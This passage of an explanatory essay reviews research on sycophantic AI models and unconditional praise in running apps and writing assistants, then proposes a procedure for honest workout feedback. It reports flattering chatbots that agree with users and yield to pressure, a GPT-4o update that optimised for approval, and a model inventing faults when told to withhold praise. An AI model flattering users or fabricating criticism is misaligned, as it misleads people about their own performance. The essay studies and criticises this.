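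After adjusting for the topic and people's initial views, the accurate version scored about half a point lower than the default on trust. It also scored 0.7 to 0.8 of a point lower than the other three versions on respect, and 0.5 to 0.6 lower on satisfaction. The gentle and affirming versions did no better than the default on any of these measures, possibly because the default was already agreeable. In three sets of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

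The accurate version also resisted pressure best. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the affirming version. Participants never saw these tests and were discussing matters of opinion, so their ratings don't show that they would prefer wrong answers.

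People may also have rated the accurate version low largely because it was curt, rather than because it disagreed with them. Naveed and Fain changed warmth and agreement together. They told the accurate version to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short, and the affirming version to be warm and never say that the user was wrong. Sun and Wang's results suggest that a chatbot can give compliments, keep its own position and still seem authentic, but Naveed and Fain didn't test a warm, accurate version.

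In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. A language model then marked the drafts from 0 to 5. The average improvement ranged from 0.24 points with the affirming version to 0.34 with the accurate one. Once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first drafts, final emails written with the other versions scored, on average, within 0.04 points of those written with the default. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be as large as about 0.2 points.

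People with the accurate version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with seven to nine for the others, but this didn't measurably improve the emails. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since 64% of participants rated their English as advanced. All four versions also had instructions to help people improve their drafts and identify problems, which probably made the affirming version less flattering.

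Only the first study collected ratings of trust, and those ratings don't show whether people would also trust an accurate assistant less when it comments on their own writing.

### Seeing the right answer

People seem to lose trust more readily when they can check what the assistant says. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version that Carro had told to agree with whatever they said. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

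Carro also revealed the correct answers to half of each group. Among people with the agreeable version, reported trust fell significantly only for those who saw the answers. But of the 16 people who followed the agreeable version throughout without seeing the answers, 15 said its responses weren't reliable or accurate. They may have followed it because that only meant keeping their own answer.

Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, which would have made it easier to notice. The results also leave out 70 people, some because the agreeable version malfunctioned and gave accurate answers.

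A larger project supports the same conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser. In the first of four experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, and the researchers chose which answer it argued for. In the first four discussions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The 123 students saw the correct answer after each discussion.

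On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student's first answer. It persuaded 95% of the students who had seen it get the first four questions right, and 61% of those who had seen it get all four wrong. The second figure is high for such an unreliable adviser, but the students had felt unsure of their own answers to the fifth question.

In other experiments in the project, people did not see the correct answers, and the chatbot's record stopped mattering. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who saw the answers followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who did not see them followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time.

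This could explain much of the conflict in the evidence. Runners see their times and students get grades, but Cheng's and Naveed and Fain's participants had no result that could show them the assistant had been too agreeable. If so, unconditional praise should reduce users' trust in a running app sooner than in a chatbot that comments on poems or gives personal advice.

Seeing the results may not fully protect users, though. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattering the other person correlated most strongly with successful persuasion, but other features of those conversations may have made them persuasive.

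### Trusting an assistant less but following it anyway

Cheng's participants didn't know that their chatbot would approve of them whatever they had done. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live chat with 2,610 people and a chatbot that always took their side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

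The warning slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity (by 0.18 standard deviations), trust in its ability (by 0.11) and the wish to use it again (by 0.15). It had no detectable effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, and they felt just as understood. A general warning is weaker than catching an assistant praising bad work, because people can accept that a chatbot flatters others and still think it is right about them.

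This result supports the third view, that flattery works even on people who know what it is. It also means that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much an assistant influences people. Similarly, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found in an experiment with 407 people that those who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more.

A company can't tell whether its app's praise still works from a survey of users' trust alone. Users who trust the app less may still judge their runs more generously after reading its compliments.

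### After several weeks

In the most relevant long study, an agreeable assistant kept its advantage over several weeks, although we would expect that advantage to fade if users see through praise with time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot were assigned 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

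Throughout the three weeks, people found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the others and felt more inclined to follow its advice. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

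These results count against the idea that constant affirmation loses its appeal within weeks, but the study made it hard for people to become disillusioned. Participants discussed personal decisions whose results might not be clear for months, and the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations, which may have made contradictions harder to notice. Participants also earned a bonus for completing all the sessions, so the study can't show how many would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

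*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people tired of a friendly manner. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers had altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, expressions of emotion and personal disclosures.

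After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because ratings had fallen for the friendly versions and risen for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions and stayed steady, so people had tired of the friendly manner without finding the assistant less useful.

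But people also became more attached. As the month went on, they felt sadder about ending their conversations, particularly with the friendlier versions. A user can evidently enjoy an assistant less and still find it harder to give up, so frequent use isn't good evidence that people still value what it tells them.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like an assistant's friendliness later. The same could be true of praise, though they didn't study it. Participants felt less understood over the month in Kirk's study but more understood in Ibrahim's. People may tire of an assistant that acts like a friend sooner than of one that agrees with them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

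Neither study included anything like months of praise for runs or essays with known results. Some of the Reddit complaints may come from people who have had that kind of experience.

### What happens to deserved praise

Once a user has learned to discount an assistant's praise, she learns little even from praise she has earned. The runner who saw her coach praise two bad sessions became 96% sure that it was the lavish coach, which praises nearly everything. Suppose the coach is an app, and its maker now makes it as selective as the other coach. The next time she isn't sure how a run went, a compliment from the improved app should raise her estimate of the chance that it was good from 50% to 82%. It raises her estimate to only about 52%, because she still thinks the app praises nearly everything.

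The runner can learn to believe the app again, but only by seeing it withhold praise. If it gives no praise for one run she knows was bad, its next compliment would raise her estimate to about 60%. After two such runs, a compliment would raise her estimate to about 78%. A company could in theory repair the damage within a few weeks, but only if users still read the comments. Those who have learned to skip the compliments may not notice when one is missing.

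Losing trust in an assistant's praise may be more serious for a writer than for a runner, who can time herself with a watch. A student who doubts a good story she has written might need an honest compliment before she enters it in a competition, but she has no reason to believe one from an assistant that has called everything she ever wrote brilliant.

Some evidence suggests that people do discount praise this indiscriminately. In the experiments by Asaba and colleagues, most adults and children passed over the tracing that the overpraising teacher called great, even though it could have been just as good as the other one. In the study by Bo and colleagues, some students treated an agreeable tone as a warning sign, and they would presumably also doubt a chatbot that agreed with a correct idea.

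The GPT-4.5 experiment is the closest test with an AI system, though it concerned advice rather than praise. On the last question, the chatbot was right for about half of the students, regardless of its earlier record. Students who had seen it make four mistakes followed its advice less, but they were no better at recognising when it was right. On one of two measures, a bad record reduced the influence of correct advice more than that of wrong advice, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

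Deserved praise might still please people who discount it, as meaningless praise pleased Fogg and Nass's participants.

None of these experiments followed people as the same AI system moved from undeserved to deserved praise. Researchers could run such a study with students who write a short essay every week. For the first eight weeks, the assistant would praise every essay by half of the students, but only essays above a certain standard by the rest. A tutor would mark all the essays, but only half of the students in each group would see their marks. From the ninth week, the assistant would praise only good essays for everyone, and no student would see a mark until the trial ended. The students would estimate their mark before and after reading each comment, which would show how much a compliment changed their minds.

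If unconditional praise makes deserved praise less believable, compliments from the ninth week on should have the least effect on students who had earlier seen praise next to poor marks. Students who had received the same praise without seeing their marks might still believe the assistant's praise, as the results of Jones and colleagues suggest. The researchers should also ask all the students how much they trust the assistant, because the answers may not match how much the compliments change their estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations among the students who saw their marks, the researchers would need about 350 of those students, or about 700 students in total.

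## Does praise tied to results serve users better?

For a company that stops praising every run, the obvious replacement is contingent praise, which a runner gets only when she meets some standard. Decades of psychological studies of feedback and praise between people support accurate feedback more strongly than they support praise of any kind.

### What feedback does to performance

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from earlier research, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who got feedback did better than about 66% of people who didn't. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

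Bad news doesn't explain those failures. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that feedback about failure and success had different effects on average. This counts against the assumption that an app must be cheerful about a bad run to avoid harming the user's performance.

Feedback that included praise improved performance by only about 0.09 standard deviations, against 0.34 for feedback without it. Kluger and DeNisi attribute this to attention, arguing that feedback works less well as people's focus shifts from the task to themselves. For example, "You're a star" makes a runner think about what sort of runner she is, while "Your last two kilometres were your slowest" makes her think about pacing.

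The figures for praise come from comparing different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain part of the gap. The figures also combine deserved and undeserved praise. They give reason to doubt that praise adds much to accurate feedback, but they can't show whether praise tied to results works better than unconditional praise.

### What praise does to motivation

Praise might still be worthwhile if it keeps people running. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1999 meta-analysis in which both children and college students reported more interest in a task after praise and similar verbal rewards, but only the college students chose to spend more of their free time on it.

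Henderlong and Lepper argue that praise must seem sincere to help. If it does, it helps most when it credits something the person controls, lets them feel that the activity is their own choice, shows them they are competent without ranking them against others, and implies a standard they can reach. They suggest that people are more likely to find gushing or very general praise insincere, but call this part of their account largely speculative because hardly anyone had tested it.

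Eighteen years later, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) found that the framework had held up well. Corpus and Good added that praise should give specific and accurate information about the quality of the work. In one field experiment during maths lessons, specific praise led to more time on task than general praise. In another study, children who believed that their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance went on to have more depression and lower achievement. Replacing an app's inflated praise with understated praise may therefore also harm users.

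Two of their other points apply directly to workout comments. Adolescents can take praise for effort as a consolation prize, and praise for strategy seems to work better. Praise can also feel controlling when it comes with a demand for more, as in "If you keep that up, you'll be a math superstar!" Strava's "keep up the great work" makes a similar but milder demand.

Most of this research is on children, but *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Corpus, 2011) reports an experiment with 111 college students. After solving puzzles, the students received praise for their ability, praise for their approach, or no praise. They then failed at another puzzle. Corpus and Good count the experiment among the studies that favour praising the process over praising the person.

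Tying praise to results could also make users less interested in the activity itself. In an experiment that Henderlong and Lepper describe, preschool children who drew to get a reward were later less interested in drawing than children who got no reward. Henderlong and Lepper think that praise people have learned to expect for good results could have the same effect, so a runner might end up running for the praise. One of the professionals who read the therapy chatbot's transcripts had a similar worry. In the experiment, however, children who got the same reward as a surprise stayed interested, so an app that praises a good run afterwards is probably safer than one that tells the runner beforehand how to earn praise.

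### One extra word

*That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), by Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on exaggerated praise. The researchers asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum to copy a Van Gogh painting of wild roses, then gave each child a note from a made-up "professional painter". Some notes said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", some left out "incredibly", and some didn't mention the quality of the drawing.

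The children then chose which figures to draw next from four pairs, each with an easy figure and a hard one. The experimenter told them they would make more mistakes on the hard figures but learn more. Compared with plain praise, praise that included "incredibly" made children with low self-esteem choose fewer hard figures and children with high self-esteem choose more.

Inflated praise did statistically significant harm only to children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, and significantly helped only those more than 0.5 standard deviations above average. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, about 10% of children are in the first group and 31% in the second. More of the children were in the range where inflated praise helped, although people often cite the experiment as proof that it is harmful.

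Adults give more inflated praise to the wrong children, those with low self-esteem. When Brummelman and colleagues asked 712 adults how they would praise children described in short passages, 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for the others. In a study at home, 114 parents praised their children an average of six times while taking them through 12 sums in about five minutes, and children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise.

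The children found "incredibly beautiful" as sincere as "beautiful", and didn't conclude that the painter thought they had little ability. So neither discounting nor Wulf-Uwe Meyer's paradoxical effect explains the result. Brummelman and colleagues think "incredibly" set a standard that children with low self-esteem were afraid of not meeting next time.

The researchers assigned the notes at random, so both kinds of praise in this experiment were unconditional. The result therefore concerns how strongly to praise and doesn't show when to praise. An app can't detect its users' self-esteem, and its designers would most want to encourage a new runner who already doubts herself, so "well done" looks like a better default than "incredible".

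### A procedure for choosing the message

Nobody has tested an assistant that follows all of this advice, but it is specific enough to write down as four steps:

1. **Check for signs of injury, illness or distress.** The user's own words are the best evidence. A session that stops abruptly, a low recovery score or an unusually high heart rate is weaker evidence.
2. **Compare the result with the user's own goal for the session, then with her history.** The order matters, because a slow pace is a success on a recovery run.
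3. **Choose between concern, praise, plain description and silence.** Concern comes first if the check in step 1 found something. Praise is for a goal met or a clear improvement. Otherwise the assistant describes the session if the description could be useful, and writes nothing if it couldn't, as after a ride to the shops.
4. **Name the fact that earned any praise.** The fact should be one that would have been missing after a worse session.

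Henderlong and Lepper call plain description, such as "You scored 90%," acknowledgment, and they don't count it as praise. Acknowledgment would probably be the most common message, because most runs go neither very well nor very badly.

How often the assistant praises depends on the standard in step 2. A runner whose fitness isn't changing will still beat her recent average about half the time, so an app that praises every such run is mostly praising luck. Personal bests are a stricter standard. If her times on a regular route vary at random around the same level, her tenth run has a one in ten chance of being her fastest so far, and her hundredth a one in a hundred chance. Over 100 runs she would set about five bests, counting the first run, and about three of them would come in the first ten. Beginners would therefore get the most praise without a special rule. Each compliment would be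 true, but a lucky best isn't evidence that a runner is getting fitter.

#### A crash

A cyclist ends his ride early and writes that a car has hit him and that he is on his way to hospital.

> I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. I hope you're not badly hurt. If you hit your head, the hospital staff should know, even if you feel fine. I've paused your training plan, and you can restart it when you're ready.

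The assistant bases its response on the note at step 1, so it never considers his average speed or his consistency over the past month. The app also has to pause the plan as promised, because a reminder the next morning that he is behind on his weekly distance would make the sympathy look formulaic. If the note was a joke, like the one about the alien abduction, a sincere reply does the company no harm, except that the user might share a screenshot of it.

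#### A slow run on poor sleep

A runner covers 8 km at 6:20 per kilometre. She usually does her easy runs at about 5:50, and her watch recorded less than five hours of sleep.

> You ran 8 km at 6:20 per km, about 30 seconds per km slower than your usual easy pace. You slept less than five hours, which may be why. If you're still tired tomorrow, the intervals can wait until Thursday.

This is plain description with a practical suggestion. "Great job pushing through!" would reward her for training tired, which might be the wrong decision. The message uses "may" because the app can't tell whether lack of sleep slowed her down. It also blames the circumstances, in line with Jonsson and colleagues' finding that drivers benefited from bad news when the message attributed it to road conditions.

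#### A missed race target

A runner wanted to finish a half marathon in 1:50:00 but finished in 1:53:20. She ran the first 10 km in 50:30 and then slowed down.

> You finished in 1:53:20, which is 3:20 over your target. If you want to see where you lost time, I can go through your splits with you today or later this week.

She knows she missed the target, so the assistant doesn't pretend otherwise or look for something else to praise. It also waits until she asks before analysing the run, as Eric Meyer wanted Facebook to do with its album. If she asks, it can tell her that she ran the first 10 km at 5:03 per kilometre, ten seconds faster than her target pace, and the rest at about 5:40. This is criticism of her pacing, which she can change next time.

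#### A real personal best

A runner covers 10 km in 48:52. Her previous best was 49:40, and she has been practising not starting too fast.

> 48:52 is your fastest 10 km by 48 seconds. You ran the second half 28 seconds faster than the first, which is what you've been practising. Well done.

The praise names two facts that would not have been true of a worse run, and the second is about strategy. Before giving it, the assistant should check that the personal best is real. If the watch overestimated the distance by 1%, that error alone would make the time look about 29 seconds faster. An improvement of 48 seconds is larger than that error, but if the improvement were only ten seconds, the assistant should say the run was "probably" a personal best.

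A writing assistant could follow the same steps, although it usually has no finishing time to use. It can compare a draft with the assignment and the previous draft, then write, "You now answer the objection about cost, which the last version skipped." The student can check that comment, and it would have been false of the earlier version.

### How to phrase unwelcome feedback

Choosing the right content doesn't settle the wording. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, compared three ways in which a chatbot can tell people that they are about to do the wrong thing. They asked 158 Americans to imagine situations such as having high blood pressure, having decided to eat better, and now planning a dinner of fast food. Each participant told a chatbot based on GPT-4o about two such plans and received a one- or two-sentence correction in one of three styles:

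- The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television."
- The polite chatbot made suggestions, such as asking whether the person had considered a lighter meal.
- The "leaky" chatbot appeared to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself, for example by starting to call the television "less necessary".

The researchers were interested in reactance, the irritation people feel when somebody seems to threaten their freedom to choose. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

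| | Direct | Polite | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot scored best on everything except surprise, though some participants called it boring. The leaky chatbot seemed funnier and more human, but annoyed people about as much as the direct one. Even the polite chatbot scored below the midpoint for persuasiveness, and all three styles made people stop and think to about the same degree.

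This is weak evidence against frankness, because the direct chatbot was also bossy. It told people what they should and shouldn't do and gave no reasons. Feedback such as "You finished 3:20 outside your target" is direct without telling anyone what to do. The participants were also reacting to corrections of imaginary plans, not to feedback on a race they had just run, and the researchers recorded what people said they felt, not what they ate or bought.

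The leaky style can also make an assistant less believable. Its slips are deliberate, and a user who realises this has a reason to doubt the assistant's compliments too.

Cox and colleagues cite two earlier studies that complicate the case for politeness. In one, people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while an impolite robot made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. In the other, people found a direct request less threatening, and complied with it more often, when they were also told they could refuse. If a runner with a sore knee plans a hard session, an assistant could use the second result to give advice that is as clear as an order but leaves the decision to her: "I'd skip the intervals until the knee settles. It's up to you."

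### What developers have changed

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants.

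These rules fit the procedure fairly well, since attending to circumstances is its first step and using context is part of its second. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that goes further and criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which describes the faulty GPT-4o update well.

OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which described the default manner as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Mowshowitz regrets the removal of passages about kindness and loving humanity, and doesn't think they were merely about style. If ChatGPT becomes less warm but stays as accurate, users may like it less. But Mowshowitz finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so a dramatic change in ChatGPT's manner seems unlikely.

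Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people and to be tactful without being dishonest, but leaves Claude to judge how to do both when someone has had a bad race.

If Google's October 2026 update improved its Fitbit coach's memory, the coach should be better at comparing a run to the user's own goal and might stop mentioning a cold the user no longer has.

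Users can also change an assistant's tone. The writer with the sore throat had asked Google's coach during set-up to be understanding, and ChatGPT has offered a choice of personalities since 2025. Such settings can make an assistant gentler or drier, but they don't give it a standard for praise. A runner who picks a stern coach may get "Acceptable" after every run instead of "Amazing".

None of these companies appears to have published a measurement of whether its changes made praise more accurate or left users better off. It may be too early for OpenAI to have one, because the company has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist made five informal attempts to get flattery out of ChatGPT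 and got a better impression than the users who think it is as bad as ever, but five attempts by one person can't show much about an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

A company could run a first test in an afternoon by having the old and new versions of its system comment on a few hundred stored sessions, half of which met the user's goal. If the old version praises nearly all the sessions and the new version praises mostly those that met the goal, the change has made praise a better indicator of success. This test wouldn't show whether users run more or get injured less, which would take a proper trial.

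### Objections to the procedure

Sensors miss a lot of what matters. A watch records that a runner was 40 seconds per kilometre slower than usual, but not that she was pushing a toddler in a buggy. The procedure can't solve this, but it reduces the harm, because a plain description relies on fewer assumptions than praise or criticism. "Slower than usual" is true with or without the buggy. If the purpose of a run would change the message, the app can prompt the runner beforehand to choose easy, hard or race with a single tap.

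Concern is harder to get right than description, because injuries and illnesses are rare. Suppose that five in every 1,000 workouts involve an injury or illness, and that the app's sensors detect four of the five but also raise a false alarm on 2% of the healthy workouts. That makes about 20 false alarms, so only one alarm in six is right. If the app sent "I'm sorry you're unwell" after every alarm, users would learn to ignore it. When the only evidence is a heart rate, the app should ask ("Your heart rate was high for this pace. Are you feeling all right?") and express sympathy only when users say that something has happened.

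A company may also fear that users will leave a blunt coach for a flattering one. This is the most serious objection because there is evidence for it. People rated the accurate assistant in Naveed and Fain's study lower than the default, and the affirming chatbot in Ibrahim's study kept its lead for three weeks. Fong (2014) writes in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* that the most prominent view in psychology is that negative feedback generally harms motivation, although rival theories hold that it is sometimes neutral or even helpful. Kluger and DeNisi's reassuring result was about performance, and feedback can't improve the performance of people who have stopped using the app.

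The procedure doesn't call for bluntness. None of the four messages scolds anyone, and an assistant can accept a person warmly without approving of the result, as Carl Rogers recommended. Sun and Wang's participants also found a chatbot full of compliments reasonably authentic as long as it kept its own position. But some users want unconditional praise, and a company that follows the procedure might lose a few of them. Only a trial that counts who leaves could show how many, and whether the people who stay get more out of the app.

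Honest feedback can annoy users as much as flattery, as Garmin's watches show. They give a runner the training status "Unproductive" when she is training enough but her estimated fitness, which the watch calculates from pace and heart rate, is falling. Runners often complain about the label, which sounds like a judgment on weeks of effort even though a hilly route or a loose strap can be enough to lower the estimate.

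This feedback is tied to results, so that alone isn't enough to make feedback useful. In Kluger and DeNisi's terms, "Unproductive" draws the runner's attention to herself and away from her running. It also hides the uncertainty and suggests nothing she could do. A plain description would avoid most of that: "Your estimated fitness has dropped slightly in the past two weeks, though you've trained as much as usual. Heat, hills or tiredness can cause this." Some runners would still dislike it, like the woman who was furious about her sleep debt, and they should be able to turn it off.

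Finally, a language model instructed to withhold praise may start inventing faults, as Claude did after a user complained about leniency. For workouts, the company can largely prevent this by having ordinary code choose the type of message. The code can check whether 48:52 is less than 49:40 and pass the relevant facts to the model, which then only has to write the sentences.

There is no such shortcut for essays, because the student wants the model to judge the work. The company can require the model to quote the passage behind every criticism and compliment, and tell it that "I found no serious problems" is an acceptable answer. A criticism may still be wrong, but the student can check it against the quoted passage.
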